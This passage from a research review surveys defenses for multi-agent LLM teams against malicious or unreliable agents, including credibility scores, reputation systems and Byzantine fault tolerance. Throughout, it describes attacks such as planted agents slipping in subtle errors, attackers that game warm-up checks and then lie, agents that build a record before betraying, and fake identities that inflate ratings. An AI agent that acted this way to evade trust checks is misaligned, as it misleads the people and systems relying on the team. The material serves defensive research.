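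### Sharing credit and blame

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, divide a reward for the joint answer among the agents. Each agent has a credibility score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. For every question, the system goes through five steps:

1. The agents draft answers, exchange messages and revise.
2. A coordinator, which is another language model, reads the answers along with the agents' scores and writes the team's answer.
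3. A judge model rates that answer with a reward between −1 and 1.
4. The judge reads the message log and estimates each agent's share in producing the answer.
5. The system updates the scores.

The update rule is

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η (eta) sets how fast scores change. The agents with the most influence gain most from a good answer and lose most from a bad one.

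Suppose η is 0.2 and a team has three agents. The team's first answer is wrong and earns a reward of −1, and agent A contributed most to it. The second answer is right and earns a reward of 1, and agent C contributed most to it.

| Agent | Share in wrong answer | Score after round 1 | Share in right answer | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.1 | 0.449 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.470 | 0.3 | 0.498 |
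| C | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.6 | 0.549 |

Agent A's first update, for example, is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.44. In a weighted vote on the third question, A and B together would still outweigh C by 0.947 to 0.549. If A and B then contributed equally to a wrong answer in every round, and C contributed nothing, C would outweigh them only after six more rounds. A larger η would speed this up, but one unlucky answer would then reduce an honest agent's weight more.

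The paper's worked examples don't quite follow its printed rule. They compare each agent's contribution with an equal share, which is 0.20 in a team of five. An agent that contributed less than that to a wrong answer therefore gains credibility. If the same comparison applies after right answers, an agent that was right but persuaded nobody would lose credibility.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents and the coordinator ran on small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B), and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Accuracy was higher when the coordinator saw the scores in all but one reported comparison, usually by 5 to 20 percentage points. The exception was a chain of Mistral agents, which lost 7 points on open-ended research questions. On multiple-choice questions about math and statistics, accuracy stayed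 near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were malicious, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%.

On grade-school math problems, however, a plain majority vote beat credibility scoring, even though most of the agents were malicious. The vote counted final answers, and some malicious agents had switched to the right answer during the discussion, which makes this a mild test of defenses against attackers.

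### Where the reward comes from

Credibility scores depend on how well the judge evaluates answers. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the accuracy of the Qwen teams on grade-school problems fell by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. Teams with credibility scores solved at most 16% of 50 such problems, while a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion. A stronger judge would help, but the researchers point out that it might then be better to have the judge do the task.

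Dividing the reward among agents is a separate problem. In one published example, the right answer was B and the team answered C. An agent that had chosen B in every answer shown lost credibility because the judge gave it a large share of the blame, while the agent that had insisted on C lost none. The penalized agent deserved to lose credibility because it was one of the malicious ones, but the penalty didn't reflect who had been right.

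When agents don't exchange messages, the system can calculate each agent's contribution instead of asking the judge to estimate it. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which compares the reward for every possible subgroup with and without a given agent and averages the differences. Each subgroup's answer still needs a reward. A team of five has 31 subgroups, and each extra agent roughly doubles the number. In this setting, the scores raised the share of fully correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points on three sets of questions.

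Without known answers or a reliable judge, a score can come to measure agreement instead of accuracy. Suppose two search agents rely on a website that is wrong about dams, a third reads council minutes, and the judge approves whatever most agents say. The two agents share the credit for each answer. With η at 0.2, their scores rise by 10% per question, from 0.5 to 0.81 after five questions. The third agent gets no credit and stays at 0.5. The two could already outvote the third together, but now either one outweighs it alone, even on a question where the two disagree.

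Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MiniRep* that agent debates lack the feedback available in the online markets where reputation systems developed. A buyer sees whether a particular seller delivered, but the only visible outcome of a debate is the joint answer, and a fabricated consensus can make a wrong answer look reasonable. A team can get better feedback from questions with known answers, running code, or later events such as an engineers' report, but these cover only part of its work.

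### Profiles built from past answers

A receiver can also judge a peer's record itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) began by testing whether models use a record at all. They showed small models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, followed by a new question with both peers' answers and reasoning. After training on such cases, Qwen2.5 3B answered 86.5% of math questions correctly. They then switched the peers' roles for the new question only. A model that relied on the record should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answer, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%, which showed that the model was mostly judging the new answers and ignoring the history.

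Epistemic Context Learning therefore separates the two tasks. In the first stage, the model receives only the past questions and each peer's answers, and writes a profile of each peer's reliability, so a persuasive new answer can't influence the profile. In the second stage, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. In the explicit version, the profile must include the name of the most trustworthy peer. Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models with a reward for naming the right peer, and used the larger models without extra training.

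The history doesn't mark which answers were correct, so the model has to judge them from its own knowledge. It needs to judge only enough of them correctly to tell which peer is more reliable. The larger models picked the reliable peer more than 85% of the time.

In the harder of two main tests, each model had four peers and five past rounds. One peer was always right, and the other three gave wrong answers with subtle errors. The table shows the percentage of 40 graduate-level science questions that each model answered correctly when it saw its peers' answers but not their reasoning.

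| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Peers and explicit profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (trained) | 55.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Each question is worth 2.5 points here, so the smaller differences mean little. On 90 questions from a wider range of subjects, all eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored higher with a profile, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The gains were less consistent when all the peers tried to answer correctly and differed only in ability.

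The setup is favorable because one peer never errs, so a model that identifies it can copy its answer. Copying backfired in the switched-roles test, where Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with a profile dropped by more than 40% when the trusted peer turned out to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too much on a peer that later fails or comes under an attacker's control.

### How one stubborn agent moves a group

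Trust scores matter most when an agent won't change its mind. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. The epidemic model described earlier follows the chance that an agent holds a claim. The Friedkin-Johnsen model follows how strongly each agent believes it:

bᵢ(t+1) = γ sᵢ + (1 − γ) [α bᵢ(t) + (1 − α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)].

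Here sᵢ is agent i's initial view and bᵢ(t) is its view in round t. Gamma (γ) is the agent's attachment to its initial view, and alpha (α) is its resistance to changing its current one. The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that agent i places in agent j, and the weights each agent assigns add to 1. An agent's new view is a mixture of its initial view, its current view and a trust-weighted average of its peers' views.

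Suppose five agents in a full mesh discuss whether engineers inspected the dam. Four honest agents start with a belief of 0.1, and one stubborn agent always reports 1. Each honest agent trusts its four peers equally, so the stubborn agent's weight is 0.25. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0, so the honest agents have no lasting attachment to their initial view. After one round, their belief is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.21. It reaches 0.54 after five rounds and 0.76 after ten. It keeps approaching 1 because only the stubborn agent never changes its report, even though the others trust it no more than they trust each other.

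Honest agents that keep some attachment to their initial view are not completely taken over. If γ is 0.2, they settle at 0.40. A designer can limit the suspect's influence further by adding honest agents, making them more resistant, or reducing their trust in the suspect.

| Change to the team | Honest agents' final belief |
|---|---|
| None (γ = 0.2, α = 0.5, trust in stubborn agent = 0.25) | 0.40 |
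| Eight honest agents instead of four | 0.28 |
| More resistance to changing the current view (α = 0.8) | 0.25 |
| More attachment to the initial view (γ = 0.5) | 0.20 |
| Less trust in the stubborn agent (0.05) | 0.18 |

Adding agents takes more computation and helps least when the stubborn agent is at the center of a star network. Making agents more attached to their initial views takes no extra computation, but it also blocks good arguments. If the four agents had started at 0.9 and the stubborn agent had read the council minutes and correctly reported 0, they would have settled at 0.60 without any change and at 0.80 with more attachment. Reducing trust in the stubborn agent would have left them at 0.82, so lowering trust is useful only if the track record correctly identifies the unreliable agent.

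The equation fits real discussions well. Abedini and colleagues had agents built on six language models report their beliefs over ten rounds, then fitted the equation's parameters to those reports. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and task. When they fitted it only to the rounds through round seven and predicted the last three, it explained 77% to 97%.

They also measured attack success on questions that all the honest agents got right with no attacker. Attack success was the share of honest agents' answers that started right and ended wrong. In teams of six, it averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star network, 33% in a full mesh and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. Larger teams were generally safer. Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and persuasive helped most models but hardly helped Ministral 3 14B, the smallest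 model.

### Trust based on test questions

Abedini and colleagues set trust weights using questions whose answers the system's owner knows. In the warm-up version, agents answer ten such questions before the real work starts, and each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64 and one that gets 40% right has a weight of 0.16. In the spot-check version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of questions during the work. Both versions score the answer an agent gives before it hears from its peers, so credit doesn't have to be divided among agents. The weight appears next to each message, and the agents reading it are told to rely on the weight more than on how many agents agree.

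An attacker that expects the warm-up can answer its questions correctly and then start lying. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for an ordinary attacker and for one that uses this strategy.

| Model | Ordinary attacker, no defense | Ordinary, spot checks | Ordinary, warm-up | Gaming, warm-up | Gaming, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 35 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
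| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 5 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The warm-up worked for every model against the ordinary attacker, but it was far worse than no defense against the attacker that gamed it, because the honest agents now had instructions to follow the liar. GPT-OSS 120B, the hardest model to mislead without a defense, became the easiest. Adding spot checks undid much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than undefended teams facing an ordinary attacker.

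### New agents, uneven skills and late betrayals

Any system that relies on records has to decide how far to trust an agent without one. Credibility scoring starts at the midpoint, 0.5. A warm-up replaces that guess with evidence, but ten questions provide little. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer of them right about 12% of the time, and its weight will then be at most 0.36 instead of 0.64. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts every agent at full trust, including replacements for removed agents. That keeps a fixed team working, but it would be risky in an open market, where a removed agent could return under a new name.

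A single score also hides differences in skill between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of the models in their study changed between emotion classification, math and programming. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how reliable a peer is in the current situation. The system retrieves similar past debates and compares the peer's current response with its responses in those debates. The peer's confidence score is the share of those past responses that were correct, with more weight on the more similar ones. If three past responses have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and only the second was wrong, the score is (0.9 + 0.3) / 1.8 = 0.67. Readers see the label "high confidence" for scores above 0.55 and "low confidence" for scores below 0.45.

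With Qwen2.5 7B, the full system averaged 60.7% on four sets of questions, compared with 58.5% without the labels and 57.1% for ordinary debate. With Qwen3 8B, the labels added only about one percentage point. Each team seems to have run on a single model, so these tests don't show how well the method would work for a team of real specialists. The method also requires the outcome of each past debate. Jin and colleagues warn that a memory built from consistent mistakes could strengthen a wrong consensus.

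The most serious objection to trusting an agent on its track record is that it can behave well until the stakes are high. DynaTrust responds by making trust fall faster than it rises. An agent's trust score is the share of its recorded evidence that is good, and each unsafe action counts many times as much as a safe one. If it counts ten times as much, an agent with 20 safe actions and one unsafe action has a score of 20 / (20 + 10) = 0.67, and it needs 70 more safe actions to reach 0.90. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent's links and replaces it with a copy that has a clean memory.

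Li and colleagues report that DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. But the attacks were harmful instructions, which a reader can often recognize from the text, unlike a false inspection date. In a published run of 100 turns, DynaTrust also took until turn 69 to remove an agent that mixed attacks with normal work.

MiniRep checks an agent's current answer as well as its track record. Zhang and colleagues show why with an example in which ten agents look for the center of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, and three malicious agents with excellent records agree on a wrong one. The three win a weighted vote if each has more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the weight of an honest agent. MiniRep lowers an agent's weight if its current answer looks wrong to a small verifying model, has little support among the other agents, or shows signs of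 manipulation. It also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so that copies don't count as independent support.

With three malicious agents out of ten, MiniRep averaged 61.95% on competition math problems, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven other methods. Its lead was almost the same without an attack (66.75% compared with 59.25%), so the extra checks seem to have improved answers in general more than they protected against the attacks. In eight programming tests with attackers that first built a good record, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, by one to three percentage points, and tied in two. Counting support among agents also brings back the risk of rewarding agreement. The cap on copies reduces that risk but can't remove it if different models have read the same false page.

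Spot checks do little against an agent that lies only once. If the owner checks a random 20% of questions, a single false answer has an 80% chance of going unchecked. Even if a check catches it, the lower trust score applies only to later questions, and by then the town may have postponed its inspection.

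## What do reputation systems for open networks teach?

The owner of a fixed team knows how many agents it has and can test them. Nobody is in that position in open environments, the term *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses for settings where agents operate through public infrastructure with no central governing authority. Suppose the dam team's lead agent hires its search agents from an open market. It has never dealt with most of them, so it has to rely on what other customers say. Some of those customers may be a search agent's operator using other names. File-sharing networks had the same problem more than twenty years ago.

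### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to identify members that sent fake files. The algorithm gives more weight to ratings from members that others trust.

1. Each member subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other member. Negative results count as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its ratings add to 1. A member that reports 500 good downloads therefore has no more influence than one that reports five.
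3. A member's trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own trust. The raters' trust depends on other raters, so the calculation repeats until the numbers settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 members this took fewer than ten rounds.
4. In every round, a fixed share of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders.

The update rule is

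tᵢ(new) = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ,

where tⱼ is member j's trust, cⱼᵢ is j's normalized rating of member i, a is the share reserved for pre-trusted members, and pᵢ is member i's portion of that share.

Take a network of three members in which only A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2.

| Rater | Good minus bad downloads | Normalized ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 8, C: 2 | B: 0.8, C: 0.2 |
| B | A: 6, C: −3 | A: 1, C: 0 |
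| C | B: 500 | B: 1 |

All trust starts with A and then flows along the ratings.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.256 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.114 |
| Settled | 0.519 | 0.398 | 0.083 |

In round 2, for example, B receives 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.16) = 0.256.

C could also register a second identity, D, and have the two rate only each other. Without the reserved share, the trust that A gives C would circulate only between C and D, and they would eventually hold all of it. With the reserved share, C settles at 0.182 and D at 0.146, so one fake identity still more than doubles C's score. If A had never given C a good rating, both would have zero, because rating each other can only multiply trust that comes from outside the pair.

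In simulations where 40% of members sent fake files and praised each other, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust reduced bad downloads from about 87% to about 10%. About 5% of downloads were bad even without malicious members, since honest members make mistakes. The result depends on choosing the pre-trusted members well, because a malicious one would pass trust straight to the rest of its group.

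### Classic attacks and their cost to newcomers

*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) surveys the common attacks on reputation systems. Each attack has a standard defense, but most of these defenses also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

| Attack | Standard reply | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| One party registers many identities (a Sybil attack) | Charge for each identity, or tie it to a real-world one | They pay before they earn anything, or give up anonymity |
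| A member with a bad record registers again | Start every new identity at the bottom | They look the same as returning offenders and get little work |
| Members praise each other | Weight each rating by the rater's own standing | Praise from other newcomers counts for almost nothing |
| Members file false complaints about a rival | Discount raters whose reports differ sharply from the rest | Their true complaint about a popular member looks like an outlier |
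| A member builds a good record in order to exploit it | Make trust fall faster than it rises | One early mistake can outweigh a short good record |

Fake identities are the most basic problem because they make the other attacks easier. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, attacks using fake identities are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. According to Xia and Wang, Cheng and Friedman later proved that no rule in a broad class of reputation rules that treat all members alike can be immune to these attacks. This helps explain why EigenTrust needs pre-trusted members, although C in the example above gained from a fake identity even with a pre-trusted member.

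When people can easily replace their identities, newcomers who have done nothing wrong are treated with suspicion. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that a large degree of cooperation can still survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. Without this convention, anyone with a bad reputation would benefit from starting over under a new name.

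EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, the same score as a member that has sent only fake files, so nobody gains by registering again. To give newcomers a chance, it sends 10% of downloads to members with a score of zero. An attacker could fill that pool with thousands of fake identities, and honest newcomers would then almost never be chosen. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who joins to first solve a puzzle that only a person can solve. That defense is weaker now that software can solve many such puzzles, and a test meant to keep software out doesn't suit a market of AI agents.

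In the simulations, malicious members did better by building a good record to exploit than by praising one another. They did the most damage when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They could also divide the work, with some members sending only good files and using the trust they earned to recommend others that sent only fakes. The group then needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 fakes accepted, compared with more than 1,000 when every member mixed good files with fakes. The recommenders never sent a bad file, so their own record gave no reason to distrust them.

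### Ratings in a public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. One registry gives each agent an identity and another collects ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until May 13, a total of more than 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

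The registry stops registered owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate the agent from a new wallet. Raters don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

A new wallet must receive funds for transaction fees before it can post a rating, so Xiong and colleagues searched for coordinated reviewers by looking at where those funds came from. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source, then recalculated every agent's average score without the flagged ratings.

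| Chain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents with only flagged ratings | Agents with both kinds | Median change in their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 164 | −11.0 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | 154 | +9.1 |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | 2,677 | +0.2 |

On Ethereum, the agents that looked most ready for business lost the most points when flagged ratings were removed. Among the 144 that had a valid file, a listed service and both flagged and unflagged ratings, the median fall was 15.9 points. Another 61 agents with a valid file and a service had only flagged ratings, so they had no score left to compare. Xiong and colleagues infer that manipulators on Ethereum inflate the ratings of agents customers are most likely to choose. The other chains don't fit that explanation, because removing flagged ratings raised the median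 score there.

A shared funder is circumstantial evidence, because a company that sets up wallets for its customers could be the first funder of many people who have never met. But some of the groups are hard to explain that way. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and nearly three in four of those ratings were exactly 70. This looks automated but not much like self-promotion, and an automated rating service isn't necessarily dishonest, so "coordinated" is a safer description of the flagged ratings than "fake". The difference may not matter much to a customer, because ratings from 20 wallets under common control still amount to one opinion.

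A declared proof of payment did not help separate the two kinds. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The registry doesn't check the proofs, so a reviewer can write anything in that field.

The registry's built-in summary is also fragile. It takes a plain average and sets almost no limit on the value of a rating, so one extreme entry could pull the most-rated agent from 99.9 to zero despite its 1,552 ratings. Even with scores capped at 100, a single top rating would lift the median agent above 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting each funder's influence and requiring every rating to refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a payment or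 an attested task. *AgentValve* (2026) also warns that a global score does not limit how much money a buyer risks.

### Ratings from payments

A payment is harder to fake than a rating if the money has to go to someone else. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore rate service providers using payments instead of opinions. They did the work at Circle, the company behind USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied, so their employer has an interest in the results. The data cover 66.1 million payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

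Anduin rates a provider separately for each buyer. It looks for paths from the buyer to a provider the buyer already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to a new provider that customer also pays. The total paid at each step limits how much trust the path can carry.

Suppose the town's lead agent has paid a records service $4 and is considering a new search agent. One other customer has paid the service and the search agent $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each. The three versions of Anduin differ in how they use the town's $4.

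| Version | Use of the town's $4 | Search agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | Both customers share it | 4 |
| Sum | Each customer gets a separate $4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified flow | The two amounts form a common pool of $8 | 8 |

A dishonest search agent could invent a thousand customers and have them pay it any amount, because the money would stay with its operator. But to create a path, those customers also have to pay the records service, and the operator doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at the buyer's known providers can't raise its score above m in any version, however many identities it creates.

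The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker. An agent that first sells good work and then cheats breaks the second assumption. The cost may also be lower than it looks if the attacker can use the services it buys.

The baseline is collaborative filtering, a method familiar from online shops. Here it scores each provider new to the buyer by counting how many of that provider's customers have also paid one of the buyer's existing providers, regardless of the amount. Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. They checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the lowest cost of putting a planted provider at the top of buyers' lists.

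| Rule | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost to top all 813 lists | Cost for the 79 biggest spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $53 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $4,096 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $3,183 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $5,490 |

Amplified flow predicted choices about as well as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Maximum flow predicted poorly because it gave many candidates the same score. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total in the previous 90 days. An attacker targeting only the biggest spender would pay $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent, so a single valuable customer remains a cheap target. A place in the top 25 on every list costs $554 under amplified flow.

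Newcomers do badly here too, because a buyer who has made no payments gets no ratings of providers, and a provider stays unrated until someone who shares a provider with the buyer has paid it. The 813 buyers were also a small, unusually active minority of the 136,646 in the data, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the system would serve everyone else.

### A separate score for each skill

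EigenTrust gives each member one score, though an agent that is good at finding council minutes may be bad at reading engineering drawings. Separate scores for each skill solve this but leave little evidence behind each score. Xia and Wang therefore study systems that borrow evidence from related skills. With two skills, the estimate for the first is

(n₁ o₁ + β n₂ o₂) / (n₁ + β n₂),

where n is the number of tasks an agent has done in a skill, o is its average result, and β sets how much a task in the related skill counts.

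In simulations, borrowing evidence from related skills worked better than either a single score or fully separate scores when agents differed a lot, had done few tasks in each skill, and tended to be good or bad at related skills together. With one task per skill, the average loss from choosing the wrong agent was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with fully separate scores. A single score is enough if agents are much alike, and borrowing adds nothing if there is plenty of evidence for each skill.

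The gain on real agents was small. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks across seven apps. Choosing the best agent for each app instead of the best overall raised the average result from 0.743 to 0.784. They chose the agents and measured the gain on the same tasks, which favors choosing by app. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

Borrowing also lets an agent carry a reputation from an easy skill into one it doesn't have. Let β be 0.1. An honest agent has done 24 tasks in each skill, averaging 0.8 in the skill the job requires and 0.9 in the related one, so its estimate is (19.2 + 2.16) / 26.4 = 0.81. A newcomer has done one related task perfectly and none in the required skill. Its estimate is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so it gets the job. Neither a smaller β nor a limit on related tasks changes this, since both cancel out of the fraction. When Xia and Wang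 simulated this attack on two of the real skills, the loss rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. An attestation wouldn't expose the newcomer either, because its record is genuine.

The only effective defense found was to ignore an agent's record in related skills until it has done at least one task in the skill itself. This reduced the loss to zero. An attacker can get past the rule by doing one such task and failing, but it then needs 64 perfect tasks in related skills to win the job, and after two failures even 64 were not enough. The rule also prevents honest agents from using their record in related skills on their first task in a new skill, when they have nothing else to show.

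### Good records and false claims

All of these systems rate members, but a team of agents has to decide whether to trust individual messages. Of the 19 reputation systems for distributed networks that Wu and Konstantinidis classified, 18 evaluate only how members behave, and one also evaluates the data members share. Anduin's accuracy figure likewise measures whether a buyer went on to pay a provider, not whether the provider's answers were true.

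Kamvar and colleagues describe a member that answers one request in a hundred with an infected file and the rest with good files. They acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address this case. An honest search agent that misreads one notice in a hundred would have the same record. From its score, the lead agent could expect about one false report in a hundred, but couldn't identify the report about the dam as the false one.

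The customer's rating may not help the next customer either, because people may rate a report before they discover a mistake in it. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out when they play it. But the town would pay for a well-written report with the mistaken claim that engineers inspected its dam in 2024, leave a good rating, and might not learn of the mistake until the next inspection in 2029.

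## How many faulty agents can a group tolerate?

The lead agent can ask several agents the same question and compare their answers instead of relying on one agent's record. How many faulty agents the group can tolerate depends on whether a faulty agent can tell different members different things and whether the honest agents agree.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) answered this question for computers. It describes generals around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. A member with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, including telling different members different things.

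In the basic version of the problem, one member sends a value to all the others, and two conditions must hold:

1. All honest receivers use the same value.
2. If the sender is honest, they use the value it sent.

Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to meet both conditions when f of them are faulty.

### Three members and one fault

Suppose a search agent tells the writer and the reviewer what happened to the 2024 inspection, and the two then tell each other what they heard. The table shows two situations that look the same to the writer.

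| Message | If the reviewer is faulty | If the search agent is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent to writer | "Canceled" | "Canceled" |
| Search agent to reviewer | "Canceled" | "Completed" |
| Reviewer to writer | "I heard completed" (false) | "I heard completed" (true) |

If the reviewer is faulty, the search agent is honest, so the writer has to use "canceled". The writer can't tell this case from the one where the search agent is faulty, so it must use "canceled" there too. In that second case, the reviewer heard "completed" directly and "canceled" from the writer, so by the same reasoning it must use "completed". The two honest agents end up with different values. Further messages don't help if the faulty agent stays consistent with what it told each of them.

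The result extends to larger groups. If six members could tolerate two faults, three members could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six. But three members can't tolerate one fault, so six can't tolerate two. Tolerating two faults therefore requires at least seven members.

A group of four can tolerate one faulty agent. Suppose the lead agent is added as a third receiver, and each receiver tells the other two what it heard from the search agent, then takes the majority of its three values. If the search agent is honest and the reviewer lies, the writer has "canceled" twice and "completed" once, so it accepts "canceled". If the search agent is faulty, all three receivers are honest, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same result.

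The procedure needs many more messages in larger groups. Sending one value takes 9 messages among four members, 156 among seven with two faults, and 3,609 among ten with three. Ordinary software can relay the messages without calling a language model, and later protocols need far fewer.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit. The writer and the reviewer can show each other what the search agent signed. If it signed both "canceled" and "completed", they know it is faulty, and both can apply a rule chosen in advance, such as treating the inspection as unconfirmed. Lamport and colleagues prove that a signed procedure works for any number of faulty members. Their proofs, with or without signatures, assume that messages arrive, that receivers know who sent them, and that they can notice a missing message.

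### Majority votes

In a majority vote, several agents answer the same question and a trusted program counts the answers. If every honest agent gives the same correct answer, f + 1 honest agents can outvote f faulty ones, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 members.

| Task | Members needed | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on one sender's value, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
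| Majority vote with a trusted counter, if all honest answers match | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |

Without a trusted counter, each member must count the votes itself, and a faulty agent could send a vote of "completed" to one member and "canceled" to another. The members would first have to agree on what each agent voted, which brings back the requirement of 3f + 1 members unless they use signatures. In a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper on the problem, Lamport says that 2f + 1 members are enough with signatures.

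### Assumptions that fail for language models

Lamport and colleagues point out that voting makes a computer system reliable only if all the working processors produce the same output. Identical programs do so when they get the same input, but language-model agents often don't, because their output is partly random and they have different roles and have read different documents.

Suppose seven agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Five are honest and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, while two always vote for the wrong answer. This group satisfies even the strict 3f + 1 rule, but its majority is right only when at least four of the five honest agents are right. That happens 73.7% of the time, which is worse than one honest agent alone. If all seven agents were honest, the majority would be right 96.7% of the time.

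Honest agents can also make the same mistake. The bounds apply whether or not faults are independent, but a designer who expects at most two faults among seven agents is usually assuming that they are. If nine agents consist of three copies each of three models, a gap in one model's knowledge can produce three faults at once, one more than nine agents can tolerate under the 3f + 1 rule. A simple majority would survive three faults, but not the six that could occur if two of the models shared the gap. In the model by Krishnamaneni and Kurni described earlier, shared bad evidence affects one case in ten but causes about 85% of the wrong majorities.

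Finally, agreement doesn't make a value true. Lamport and colleagues say their solution can only ensure that all processors use the same input, which may be meaningless if it came from a broken sensor. Seven honest agents that read the same false page can follow the protocol perfectly and still agree on its claim, and a majority can outvote an agent with better evidence.

Three designs from 2025 are meant to adapt fault-tolerant agreement to language models by assessing the quality of each answer or the reliability of the agent that gave it.

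### WBFT: a leader and weighted votes

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, give better and more trusted models a larger vote. WBFT, short for Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance, works in four steps:

1. The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the other voting models, the followers.
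2. Each follower writes its own answer. It votes against the leader's answer if it considers its own better, and otherwise votes for it.
3. If more than two-thirds of the voting weight supports the answer, the leader sends the followers a signed proof of the vote.
4. The followers check the proof and confirm. After confirmations from two-thirds of the weight, the system records the answer.

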